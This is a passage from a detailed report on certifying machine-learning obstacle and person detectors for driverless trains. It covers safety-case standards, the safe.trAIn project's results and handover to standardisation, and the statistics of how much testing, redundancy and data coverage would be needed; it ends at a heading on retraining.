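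But the train has to start braking early enough. At 100 km/h, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of two seconds before the brakes take effect, it needs about 440 metres to stop. If fog reduces the detector's range to 200 metres, braking when a person appears would be too late. Slowing to about 65 km/h would let the train stop within 200 metres. More generally, TR 5469 says that a monitor for a system with inertia must intervene while the system can still reach the safe state.

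Stopping a train is dangerous in some places. A train that catches fire in a tunnel should normally keep going until it is outside, where passengers can escape from the smoke. In the French authority's example, the train speeds up when there is smoke beside the track. Evacuating a train on a viaduct is difficult, and passengers stuck in a hot train for hours may force the doors and walk along the line.

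Frequent false stops can make a train less safe, even if each stop is a safe fallback. Emergency braking can injure standing passengers, and an operator whose trains keep stopping for plastic bags will want a less sensitive detector, which is more likely to miss real obstacles. The safety case should therefore limit false alarms as well as misses.

### SAFEXPLAIN's railway case

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to combine these architectures with deep learning on a train. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated it, and Ikerlan, a Basque research centre, was responsible for the railway case.

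According to SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), the railway team planned to check whether a safety architecture was viable for fully autonomous trains. Deep learning would detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors and estimate their positions. Other software, developed for safety, would work with it to carry out the safety function. The doors matter because a driverless train at GoA4 has no staff on board to notice a passenger's trapped arm.

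The team also expected that explainability methods could give certification authorities evidence that a detector works as intended, and could help a redundant system diagnose faults during operation. Diagnosis is the more ambitious use, because the explanation would have to be reliable on every image without an engineer to interpret it.

Ikerlan planned to simulate the inputs and outputs of the algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment or recreating complex subsystems. This is a sensible way to test an architecture, since engineers can inject a fault and see whether the monitor reacts. Simulation provides much weaker evidence about the detector, because simulated inputs may leave out the conditions in which a real camera fails.

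SAFEXPLAIN also developed a procedure for functional safety management that adds steps for data and training to the conventional development process. This is close to what the TS 22440 working group wants, but no public record links the railway case to a clause in a standard. The public entries for the series don't name contributors, and the project's description of the case mentions certification authorities but not standards committees.

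### Arguments as a standardised method

Even with a monitor, a second sensor and a good test result, someone has to explain how these together make a train safe. Standards now cover the form of that explanation.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires an assurance case to contain claims, an argument that connects them, evidence and assumptions. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Meeting the standard's requirements for structure and content doesn't make the reasoning good, since a manufacturer could comply with a well-organized argument based on poor tests.

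The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used a similar structure to analyse everyday arguments in 1958. In the 1990s, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard developed a notation of claims, arguments and evidence for safety cases, while Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, which the safe.trAIn partners later used. The idea took more than a decade to get from these safety researchers to an international standard, the first edition of 15026-2, which came out in 2011. The current edition came out in 2022.

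UL 4600 applies the method to products that operate without human supervision, especially self-driving cars. Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting, and the American standards organisation UL published the first edition in 2020. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but doesn't set a maximum accident rate. The safety case has to address long lists of hazards and pitfalls, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to overlook a difficult subject. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats UL 4600 as the standard for the overarching safety case, with more specialised standards supplying the parts.

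#### Road vehicles

ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. Simon Burton, who led the ISO working group, has also been a researcher at Fraunhofer IKS and York, so research ideas could reach the text unusually directly. The TS 22440 project drew on TR 5469, according to BSI's notice of the proposal.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use PAS 8800 with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't pick out a dark coat at dusk. PAS 8800 adds a process for passing the resulting safety requirements to the AI system.

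Under PAS 8800, developers start work on the assurance argument before they collect data or build the model, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They derive the AI's safety requirements from several sources, including the range of possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses that appear in operation. Starting with the argument helps the team see which evidence it will need. Otherwise, it may film for months without recording details it needs, such as what people were wearing.

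As a publicly available specification, PAS 8800 can last only until the end of 2030 unless ISO converts it. Experts from China and the United States are leading another international project, meant to turn general principles into measurable limits. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, quotes the project researcher Li Bo on a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours of operation, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. The railway target for an accident that kills one person is a thousand times stricter. The two figures may not be comparable, since many failures of a self-driving car don't lead to an accident. Still, the project shows that a sector committee can at least try to agree on a number.

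#### AMLAS

The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), concentrates on the learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021 as free guidance, not as a standard. It has six stages, each with a reusable pattern for part of the safety case:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
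2. Turn these into requirements that developers can measure, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Collect suitable data for training and testing.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it with data that the developers didn't use for training.
6. Check that it still meets its requirements when it is part of the real system.

Developers who find a problem at one stage go back and repeat earlier ones. AMLAS specifies the questions they must answer, but they choose the limits and test methods. A railway committee could adopt AMLAS's patterns and add numerical limits, which would probably be quicker than designing a new method.

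### An argument for the person detector

The top claim might be that, anywhere within the ODD, the detector recognises at least 9,999 out of 10,000 people on the track in time for the train to stop. The manufacturer could support this with four smaller claims that follow the AMLAS stages.

| Claim | Evidence | A question the assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The target is strict enough | Records of how often people are on this line, and the calculation of the permitted miss rate | Do the records include school holidays? |
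| The data cover the ODD | The number of images for each combination of light, weather, clothing and posture | Who chose the combinations, and what did they leave out? |
| The trained model meets the target | Results from 30,000 separate encounters | Are the encounters really separate? |
| The installed detector works as well as the tested one | Tests with the train's own camera and computer, followed by trial runs | What happens when the lens gets dirty? |

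The figure is 30,000 because a detector that misses one person in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many independent encounters without a miss (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test with no misses would therefore give the manufacturer 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below one in 10,000. Ten seconds of film may contain hundreds of images of a volunteer, but they count as one encounter. The encounters must also occur in the same mix of conditions as on the line, or the manufacturer has to correct for the difference.

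With two channels, each would need to miss no more than one person in 100, and about 300 encounters without a miss could support that. But the manufacturer would also have to claim that the channels don't miss the same people, and demonstrating this directly would again take about 30,000 encounters. Physical reasoning about the sensors can make the claim more plausible, so the second channel still improves the argument, but it doesn't remove the need for testing.

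### Can a persuasive argument be wrong?

In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they documented what they already believed.

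Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who had tested the 27 programs with Knight, argued in 2011 that this risk is built into the method. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence to the contrary. She would prefer engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Other researchers, including William Greenwell and Knight, have collected examples of fallacies from real safety arguments. A diagram can make these harder to spot, because a neat chain of boxes looks complete even when one box doesn't follow from another.

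Supporters of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know the system, but did not recommend abandoning them. He proposed calling them "risk cases". Supporters also point out that every approval rests on an argument, even if nobody writes it down. Under EN 50716, the unwritten argument is that software is safe enough if its developers used the right techniques. With a written argument for a learned component, the assessor can at least see which steps are doubtful.

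Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a more rigorous approach, Assurance 2.0, in 2020. It requires authors to look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the detector, a defeater might be that all the volunteers in the test images knew they were being filmed and stood upright. The manufacturer would then have to film people crouching or lying down, or withdraw the claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the approach to cars.

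This answers much of Leveson's objection in principle, but the manufacturer still chooses which doubts to pursue. An independent assessor can add more doubts, though the manufacturer usually pays the assessor. Some researchers have instead tried to calculate an overall level of confidence in an argument. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen such methods and found that the methods could give implausible results.

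The criticism is strongest where an argument relies on judgement, such as the judgement that the list of conditions is complete. Those judgements can be tested once the train is running. If the safety case predicts one missed detection in 10,000 encounters and the train fails to detect two people in its first 500 encounters, the argument is almost certainly wrong, however convincing it looked. UL 4600 uses indicators of this kind to check whether a safety case still holds in service. These indicators can't protect the first people the train fails to detect, so the trial runs would need a driver in the cab.

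## What did one railway research project carry into standards?

The partners in safe.trAIn wanted to find out how a manufacturer could prove that a learned obstacle detector is safe enough for a driverless regional train, and they planned from the start to turn their results into standards. When the project ended in March 2025, after 39 months, they had produced two specifications, one on terminology and one on operational design domains (ODDs). The safety argument and the test criteria, which an assessor would need most, appeared only in papers and project reports.

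### Who took part

Siemens AG led 17 organisations, including its railway subsidiary Siemens Mobility, several AI companies, two Fraunhofer institutes, two universities and three TÜV companies. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022) puts the project at €23 million, part of it from the German government.

DIN and VDE, the electrical engineering association behind DKE, were also full partners. DIN managed a work package on standardisation, meant to keep the project's results in use after it ended. DIN began by telling the other partners which standards already existed, and it arranged guest access to the joint AI committee of DIN and DKE. It also held meetings with outside experts, which led to the two specifications, according to Fraunhofer IKS.

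Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from Siemens Mobility, that the partners examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. There was too little experience with most of these to recommend how to apply them at a particular safety integrity level. The partners therefore took the structure of EN 50129, the railway standard for safety cases, and added what they thought AI required.

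### A target based on the driver

The perception system had to detect people on the track and large obstacles, such as trees, cars and landslides, that could injure the passengers. The partners started with detecting people because research on self-driving cars had already produced data and methods for that task.

To set a target, the partners compared the system with a human driver, one of the three methods that EU railway law allows. A 1993 dissertation on human error in railways gives a driver's error rate of 1 per cent, and the partners' own analysis of possible accidents led to the same figure. The target therefore allowed the system to miss at most one obstacle in 100, although a system could meet this overall figure and still perform poorly at dusk. The partners counted misses per encounter instead of per hour because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

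This target is much looser than the one miss in 10,000 calculated earlier for a train that meets someone every 1,000 hours. Part of the difference comes from rarer encounters. If a train meets one person in a year of 5,000 running hours, the regulation's design target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow one miss in 2,000. The rest of the difference comes from the comparison with a driver.

Meller and colleagues equate the target with SIL 2. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for safety functions that are rarely needed, and on that scale SIL 2 means failing in less than 1 per cent of cases. A system that only just met the project's target would fall into SIL 1.

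Siemens Mobility also cites an earlier German study, ATO-Risk, in support of SIL 2. TÜV Rheinland, one of the assessors, was more cautious because the study's risk analysis did not fully fit the project, as Röhrig (2025) explains in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. This was partly because the analysis used a scoring method that is not well established in European standards.

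### From sensors to a braking decision

The system uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. One machine-learning component finds the rails in the camera image. The software then divides the area ahead into three zones. It watches objects in the outermost zone without reacting, prepares to react when something enters the middle zone, and reacts at once when something enters the danger zone around the train's path.

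The design uses diverse channels to detect people and obstacles, combining learned detectors with conventional ones and cameras with lidar. A fusion step merges their results and tracks each object over time. Reacting to a single sensor's report causes more false alarms, while requiring several sensors to agree causes more misses. Siemens Mobility's fusion software combines both rules, and separate monitors check its output.

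### Measuring the data and the models

The partners selected and implemented 20 measures, covering model performance, robustness, explainability and data quality.

Siemens Mobility developed one data measure, ECS, with Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences. ECS compares pairs of items in a dataset. If two images are almost identical but one is labelled "person" and the other "clear", one of the labels may be wrong. ECS can also find images with few similar neighbours, which might show that the dataset has hardly any people in dark coats at dusk.

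The partners tested robustness by changing the weather, brightness and noise in images and by altering individual objects. They tested explainability by checking which concepts a model had learned. The concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" received identical scores for the class "obstacle". In a keynote in April 2025, Marc Zeller of Siemens took this to mean that the model was relying on something in the surroundings common to both. Such a model might fail to detect a person in unfamiliar surroundings, and a recall figure alone would not show why.

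A monitor for unknown objects correctly picked out a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was on its list of expected objects. These examples show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it fails.

### What the partners tested

Siemens Mobility recorded test data at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where it could drive a test vehicle fitted with sensors towards dummies of people and cars. BIT Technology Solutions, another partner, generated synthetic data. The partners ran the perception software on both kinds of data in a "virtual test field", a computer environment that carried out the tests and calculated the measures automatically. They tested individual components, combinations of components and the perception software as a whole, but did not test on a driverless train in service.

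The partners also built a process that automatically repeats the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case when developers change a model. They demonstrated automatic validation reports for two components, the track detector and one of the fusion steps.

Meller and colleagues do not say what recall the system achieved or how many encounters the tests included. By the earlier calculation, about 300 separate encounters without a miss would have been enough to support the 1 per cent target.

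The assessors were blunter about the results. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. With the braking assumed in the earlier example, a train travelling at about 118 km/h would need that distance to stop. Röhrig and Walter (2025), summarising TÜV Rheinland's report, conclude that the system's detection performance in the tests rules out its intended use.

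### The safety argument

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, sets out the safety argument for the obstacle detector. The argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The manufacturer has to show that it has dealt with each one sufficiently.

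The developers work through a concern, such as inaccurate labels, in four steps. They first identify the concern as relevant. They then divide it into specific goals for the train, such as correct labels for people near the rails. Next, they write a requirement that someone can check, perhaps that no more than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Finally, they apply measures and countermeasures, such as a second inspection of the labels, and record the results as evidence.

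The third step is the hardest because perhaps nobody knows how much a given number of wrong labels affects the train's safety. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that railway, safety and AI experts decide together. They also acknowledge that lists of concerns like theirs may be incomplete.

| Result for the obstacle detector | Number of concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable methods or documentation available | 17 | Inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, lack of robustness |
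| Mitigation not demonstrated | 4 | Synthetic data, corner cases, model uncertainty, data drift |
| Not relevant | 1 | Concept drift |

The four concerns in the second row are serious. The partners tested partly with synthetic data but could not show that results from it carry over to real images. A person in a dark coat at dusk is an example of a corner case. Data drift, the gradual change in conditions, led the French railway authority to call for monitoring in service. Even for the other 17 concerns, a suitable method doesn't mean the prototype passed.

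Zeller and Schnitzer dismissed concept drift, a change in what the detector should recognise, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. The assumption is reasonable for people but less certain for large obstacles.

The complete safety case strategy has five parts: a development process suited to AI, different detection paths, an understanding of why the system reaches its results, testing, and monitoring in operation. Strength in one part is meant to compensate for weakness in another, but several parts were weak at the same time.

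Röhrig found that the project had considered different detection paths but had not put the concept into practice. It was unclear whether the components performed better together than separately. The argument was not yet convincing on the choice of thresholds, the interpretation of images that highlight what influenced a model, or the size and representativeness of the tests. Nobody had examined whether the training tools were reliable, although an error in such a tool can end up in the detector.

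In Siemens Mobility's more favourable account, the assessors found the approach plausible but had reservations because the system was a prototype. The two accounts are compatible, since TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD both thought that the method was promising in principle but that the partners needed to apply it much more thoroughly.

### A shared vocabulary

DIN DKE SPEC 99002, published in March 2025, defines terms for AI in railway applications. TÜV Rheinland led the group that wrote it. The table of contents in DIN's *Terminology* (2025) shows about 24 pages of definitions and an annex that compares how various standards define terms such as "transparency", "redundancy" and "robustness".

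The older railway software standard EN 50128 defines robustness as the ability to detect and handle abnormal situations, while SC 42's AI standards define it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Suppose mud covers half the lens of a train camera used to detect people. If the software notices the problem and stops the train, a railway engineer could call it robust, but an AI engineer might disagree because it can no longer find people. The two could therefore sign a contract for a "robust" detector while expecting different products.

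The specification sets no requirements for algorithms or test methods. DIN says the project's two documents were meant to harmonise requirements, test procedures and safety criteria, but their content does not fully meet that aim.

### A way to describe where the train may run

DIN DKE SPEC 99004 followed in May 2025. It contains a taxonomy, an ordered set of categories for describing the ODD of a fully automated train, and explains how to use the ODD during development. Fraunhofer IKS says that Fraunhofer initiated and led the work. In *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026), VDE also says it initiated both specifications. SPEC 99004 took longer than planned, which was one reason for the project's three-month extension.

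The partners borrowed from work on self-driving cars, especially the British specification PAS 1883 and ASAM OpenODD, a machine-readable format. PAS 1883 was also a basis for ISO 34503, the international standard on ODDs for road vehicles. ISO 34503 has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. The partners had to adapt many of the road categories because railways have points and platforms instead of lanes and junctions.

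The railway taxonomy covers conditions such as infrastructure, geography, weather, light, time, other traffic and operating rules. The following table groups some of these under the branches of the road standard and gives a short, invented ODD for the regional train.

| Branch in ISO 34503 | Railway condition | Entry in the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Infrastructure | One regional line, including level crossings with barriers; no tunnels |
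| Environmental conditions | Weather | Dry weather and rain up to 5 mm per hour; no snow or fog |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight and dusk; no darkness |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | People and animals near the track; road vehicles at level crossings |
| Dynamic elements | The train itself | Speeds up to 100 km/h |

Under this ODD, testers need to combine rain with dusk. The ODD doesn't restrict clothing, so people in dark coats are included even if nobody thought of them. But it doesn't specify how many encounters at dusk the manufacturer must test or how many people the detector may miss.

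The ODD was useful within the project because everyone worked from the same description. Siemens Mobility and Fraunhofer provided it in several formats, including one for Python, so developers could use it directly in their software.

### The hand-over to Europe

The two documents are DIN SPECs, although the VDE press release *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) calls them standards. They lack the wider consensus that a European committee would have to seek. Both texts were published in English, so that committee would not need to translate them.

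DIN contacted its own railway committee and the German mirror committee DKE/K 351, and planned to present the documents to CENELEC TC 9X. WG 38, TC 9X's survey group on AI, would be the obvious recipient. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that TC 9X has started a standard based on either document.

Siemens Mobility says that R2DATO, the Europe's Rail project, accepted the general architecture of the perception system as a reference. The company calls this a contribution to European standardisation, but R2DATO is a research project and cannot issue standards.

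| Result of safe.trAIn | Where it had gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Terms | DIN DKE SPEC 99002 |
| ODD taxonomy | DIN DKE SPEC 99004 |
| General architecture | Reference architecture in R2DATO |
| Safety argument and the 22 concerns | Papers and project reports |
| The 20 measures and the 1 per cent target | Papers and project reports |
| Labelling process | Further use at Siemens Mobility |

Siemens Mobility also transferred the ODD work to AutomatedTrain, a project on trains that drive themselves to and from their parking places. AutomatedTrain uses no AI to detect obstacles. According to Global Railway Review, it too has done preparatory work for standardisation and approval. If conventional detection proves good enough for these journeys, the industry could get its first standards for driverless main-line trains without deciding how to approve a learned detector, though regional trains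 at full speed would still need a solution.

### Why the safety argument went no further

Röhrig explains that the method was too closely tied to one application and covered only the parts of the safety case that the partners could examine. Others can't transfer it directly to a different system, so it isn't ready to become a standard. Also, no set of measures is known to achieve a particular SIL for a learned component. TÜV NORD adds that assessing such a system depends more on an expert's individual judgement than on checking conformity with rules. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same detector, which a standard should prevent.

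This explains why the partners could not publish a complete recipe, but it is a less convincing reason for not publishing some of the individual parts. TÜV Rheinland describes an extra section of the technical safety report, nicknamed "Section 2½", for uncertainties typical of AI. There the manufacturer would list dangerous failures that appeared in tests but that the developers could not correct, for example because retraining might have caused new ones. Any assessor of a learned component would want this list, whatever the application. Röhrig and Walter say that EN 50126 and EN 50129 need additions of this kind.

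Timing probably played a part. The partners received their test data late, so the final safety case was ready only towards the end of the project, while the group working on SPEC 99002 had finished its text by the end of 2024. When the assessors reached their verdict, little time was left to agree on a third document.

The results also gave a committee little reason to adopt the method quickly. The prototype fell short of its required range, and the safety case left four concerns open. A committee that adopted the method at this point would be endorsing an argument that had not yet shown any detector to be safe. The vocabulary and the ODD taxonomy, however, are useful even if the detector fails.

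Commercial interests may have mattered too. Siemens Mobility filed 25 patents during the project, some of them with Siemens AG, and regards AI in safety-critical systems as a competitive advantage. It also blurred the detailed architecture diagram in its report for confidentiality. A company has less to lose by sharing definitions and weather categories than by sharing the design of its detector. Still, patents don't prevent standardisation, since owners can license them, and none of the partners cites them as an obstacle.

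## Why are learned components hard to standardise?

The safe.trAIn partners were short of time, but any committee writing requirements for a learned person detector would face most of the same obstacles, however much time it had. The first is describing what the software should do.

### A requirement that nobody can write out in full

An engineer can turn "brake if the train exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h" into a few lines of code, which a reviewer can find and test at 4, 5 and 6 km/h over the limit. "Recognise any person on the track" can't be coded this way. People crouch, carry ladders and stand half hidden behind signal posts, and no list of shapes and colours would include all of them while excluding every bush. Developers use machine learning because they can't write the rule, and the training images supply the detail it would have contained.

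Reviewing the code of a neural network trained to detect people, or measuring its code coverage, can catch an ordinary programming error, such as swapped colour channels, but not a failure to detect people in dark coats. The code contains instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and with different parameters it could recognise tumours instead. There may be millions of parameters, none of which is right or wrong by itself. Almost any image achieves high code coverage, so high coverage doesn't show that the network detects people reliably.

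Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, point out that deleting the advice against AI from the railway standards would not solve this problem, because safety would still depend on whether the training data were complete and unbiased. They describe a partial substitute for a specification. Developers write an ontology, an organised list of what the software must distinguish (such as "my track", "other tracks" and "obstacle on own track"), and the test images must cover every entry. A correct answer also fails the test if the network reached it for the wrong reason, for example by recognising a child from the doll it carries. An assessor can check all this, but the single entry "person" could still stand for endless different images.

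Another solution is to write the specification for a monitor instead of the network. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), presented at the high-speed rail congress of the International Union of Railways (UIC), describes such a design. The network estimates where the free track runs from one camera's image. A conventional safety controller then searches for rails along that path in a second camera's image. It checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes, and calculates how far the verified track extends. If it can't verify any track, the distance is zero.

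Engineers can specify and review every step of the controller. They have to show that the calculated distance is never longer than the free track, whatever the network's output. In the proof of concept, the network was trained on only 650 images, generated with a train simulation game, and reached about 90 per cent accuracy. That would be far too low for a detector working alone, but here a wrong output should only cause an unnecessary stop. The design lets the train continue only when the controller has confirmed that the track is free, whereas most detectors let it continue unless they find a person.

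The argument assumes that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. But a train is about twice as wide as its track, so someone standing just outside a rail can be in the train's way while both rails remain visible. A person lying between the rails might not hide them either. To protect these people, the controller would need its own way of detecting them, as would any monitor for a person detector. Henon says the method works best for problems that are easier to check than to solve.

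A similar limit applies to recognising railway signs. According to *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), a monitor can confirm signs that the network has detected, but engineers need other measures for signs it has missed. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) adds a map of signal locations, so the software can stop the train if the network doesn't find a signal where there should be one. This wouldn't work for detecting people, because no map shows where they will be. In simulations with 500 runs, the checker wrongly rejected an unexpected number of correct detections, and the train could still run past a missed signal in some cases.

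### How much testing would be enough?

Without a full specification to check against, the manufacturer has to rely heavily on tests. The 30,000 encounters in the example safety argument follow from a general rule. Suppose a detector misses a person with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

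For 95 per cent confidence that the true miss probability is below p, a detector as bad as p must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn has to be about 3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

The same rule works for failures per hour if n is the number of hours.

| Target | Evidence needed, with no failures | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | One train running non-stop for about 342,000 years |
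| 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 1,000 trains running non-stop for about 3.4 years |
| 1 miss in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 5,000 hours of staged tests, at ten minutes each |
| 1 miss in 100 encounters | 300 encounters | 50 hours of staged tests |

No manufacturer can drive enough to complete the test in the first row. The test in the third row is feasible but expensive, and a detector has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. Even a detector with a tenth of the target miss rate has only about a three in four chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs about 47,000 encounters.

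Measuring a higher error rate precisely can take even more data. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider a network that misses about 4 per cent of obstacles. They want 99.9 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the measured one. The number of images is then roughly

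3.09² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.001² ≈ 367,000

where 3.09 is the value from the normal distribution for that level of confidence. With a small correction, they arrive at 367,702 independent images.

#### Why video frames don't count separately

A camera that takes 25 images per second produces 250 during a ten-second approach, so 120 approaches would yield 30,000. But if the detector misses a dark coat against a dark hedge in one image, it will probably miss the coat in the next, because the two images are almost identical.

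Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per approach and ρ measures how similar the results within an approach are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 30,000 images are worth about 133 independent ones. By the rule above, a test without misses would then support a miss rate of about 2 per cent, not one in 10,000.

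Separate approaches can also be related if the same volunteer wears the same coat at the same test site. Peleska and colleagues regard independence as the crucial problem for this kind of test. Networks don't classify images the way people do, so a test team may choose obstacles that look very different to people but that the network processes in almost the same way.

#### What simulation and earlier experience can save

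A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, including some too dangerous to stage. But as with SAFEXPLAIN's simulated inputs, good results in simulation may not carry over to a real camera. The safe.trAIn partners found no published work that adequately demonstrated how to solve this problem.

Earlier experience could reduce the number of new tests. If a detector had already handled 20,000 real encounters without a miss, another 10,000 might be enough, provided the detector and the conditions were the same. There is little such experience for open lines. According to *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025), more than 80 metro lines in 48 cities run at GoA4, but it is not widely used on main lines, and the only exception the article names is the Australian mining company Rio Tinto. Haxthausen and colleagues note that Rio Tinto needed ten years to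 get driverless trains running on its 1,500 km network, and that European lines are much busier and run through more varied surroundings.

Demonstrations add very little statistical evidence. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a train that completed a full day of GoA4 operation on a test route. In the obstacle tests, it recognised buffer stops and other trains and consistently kept the planned safety distance of 15 metres. But even 24 hours without a failure would only support a claimed failure rate of one in eight hours.

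A manufacturer could also collect real images safely by running the detector on trains with drivers, without letting it control the brakes. However, the safe.trAIn partners estimated that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains would need more than 30 years to collect 30,000 encounters.

#### What redundancy can save

Redundancy could offer the largest saving. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assumes that each detection channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Each module in the system combines a conventional channel with a learned one and reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. Three modules run in parallel, and the train brakes if they disagree.

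The calculation has three steps:

1. Both channels in a module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
3. The train meets an obstacle, or its sensors deliver degraded data, twice in 24 hours, so it fails about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour.

The target for a slow freight train, which endangers fewer people than a passenger train, is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or SIL 3. On paper, six mediocre channels beat it by a factor of almost 300, and each needs testing only at the 4 per cent level. (For a single module, the paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This does not affect the final result.)

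This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 goes undetected by all six, perhaps because it has almost no contrast with the background, the failure rate rises to about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 80 times the target. To stay within the target, such shared misses must affect fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000. Demonstrating that directly would take 2.5 million encounters, so combining channels would no longer reduce the testing needed.

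Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence indirectly. For each image, they identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, then use a standard statistical test to check whether the channels' choices are related. This could reveal that two channels work in the same way. It is less convincing as proof of independence, because the test can miss a weak relationship, and even a very weak one is enough to invalidate the calculation. Two channels can also rely on different pixels and still both fail to detect a person in a dark coat at dusk.

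EN 50129 also presents a formal obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that it accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, not against mistakes that a network has learned, so a manufacturer can't use the calculation under that standard alone.

### When the test images don't match the line

These calculations assume that test conditions resemble those on the line. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 per cent of people in daylight and 2 per cent at dusk. If 2 per cent of test encounters are at dusk, its overall miss rate is 0.14 per cent. If 10 per cent of encounters on the line are at dusk, the same detector misses 0.29 per cent of people there, about twice the test rate.

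A manufacturer that knows the real mix can correct for this by giving the dusk results more weight, but it can't do the same for situations that nobody recorded. Haxthausen and colleagues say that railways have far fewer training images than carmakers, which makes estimates of failure rates much less trustworthy. *Artificial intelligence in railways* (De Donato, Tang and colleagues, 2023) adds that hazardous events are so rare that building a suitable dataset is extremely difficult. It also reports a 2020 survey of about 60 people from research institutes and railway companies. The researchers rated concerns about safety and trustworthiness as the greatest barrier to AI, while the practitioners were more interested in sharing data. Sharing would help with rare events in particular, since an event recorded by one railway may be missing from every other railway's dataset.

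Peleska and colleagues propose a more ambitious method. They use the mathematics of the network to sort images into classes that the network handles in the same way. Testers then draw images at random and record which classes appear. If they keep finding new classes, they know that they have not yet seen them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a class that makes up one image in 1,000, they need about 3,000 draws, by the same rule as before.

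The estimated miss rate is the share of images in classes that the network gets wrong, plus the estimated share in classes that nobody has found yet. If these are 3 and 0.5 per cent, the estimate is 3.5 per cent, before a margin for statistical error. Counting every undiscovered class as a miss is suitably cautious, and the method gives assessors a more meaningful measure of coverage than code coverage. But the testers sample from a database, and if it contains nobody in a dark coat at dusk, no amount of sampling will reveal that gap. Gleirscher and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the method, say that it requires considerable effort and leave a detailed study of the cost for later.

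Even a good dataset becomes outdated as the edge of the track changes in appearance. Haxthausen and colleagues mention growing vegetation, new noise barriers and bans on effective weedkillers as causes. Monitoring the detector in service requires a driver or an independent sensor, because the detector's own output doesn't show when it has missed someone. On a driverless train, equipment that detects collisions would at least record the worst misses, but only after people had been hit.

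### When retraining changes the product

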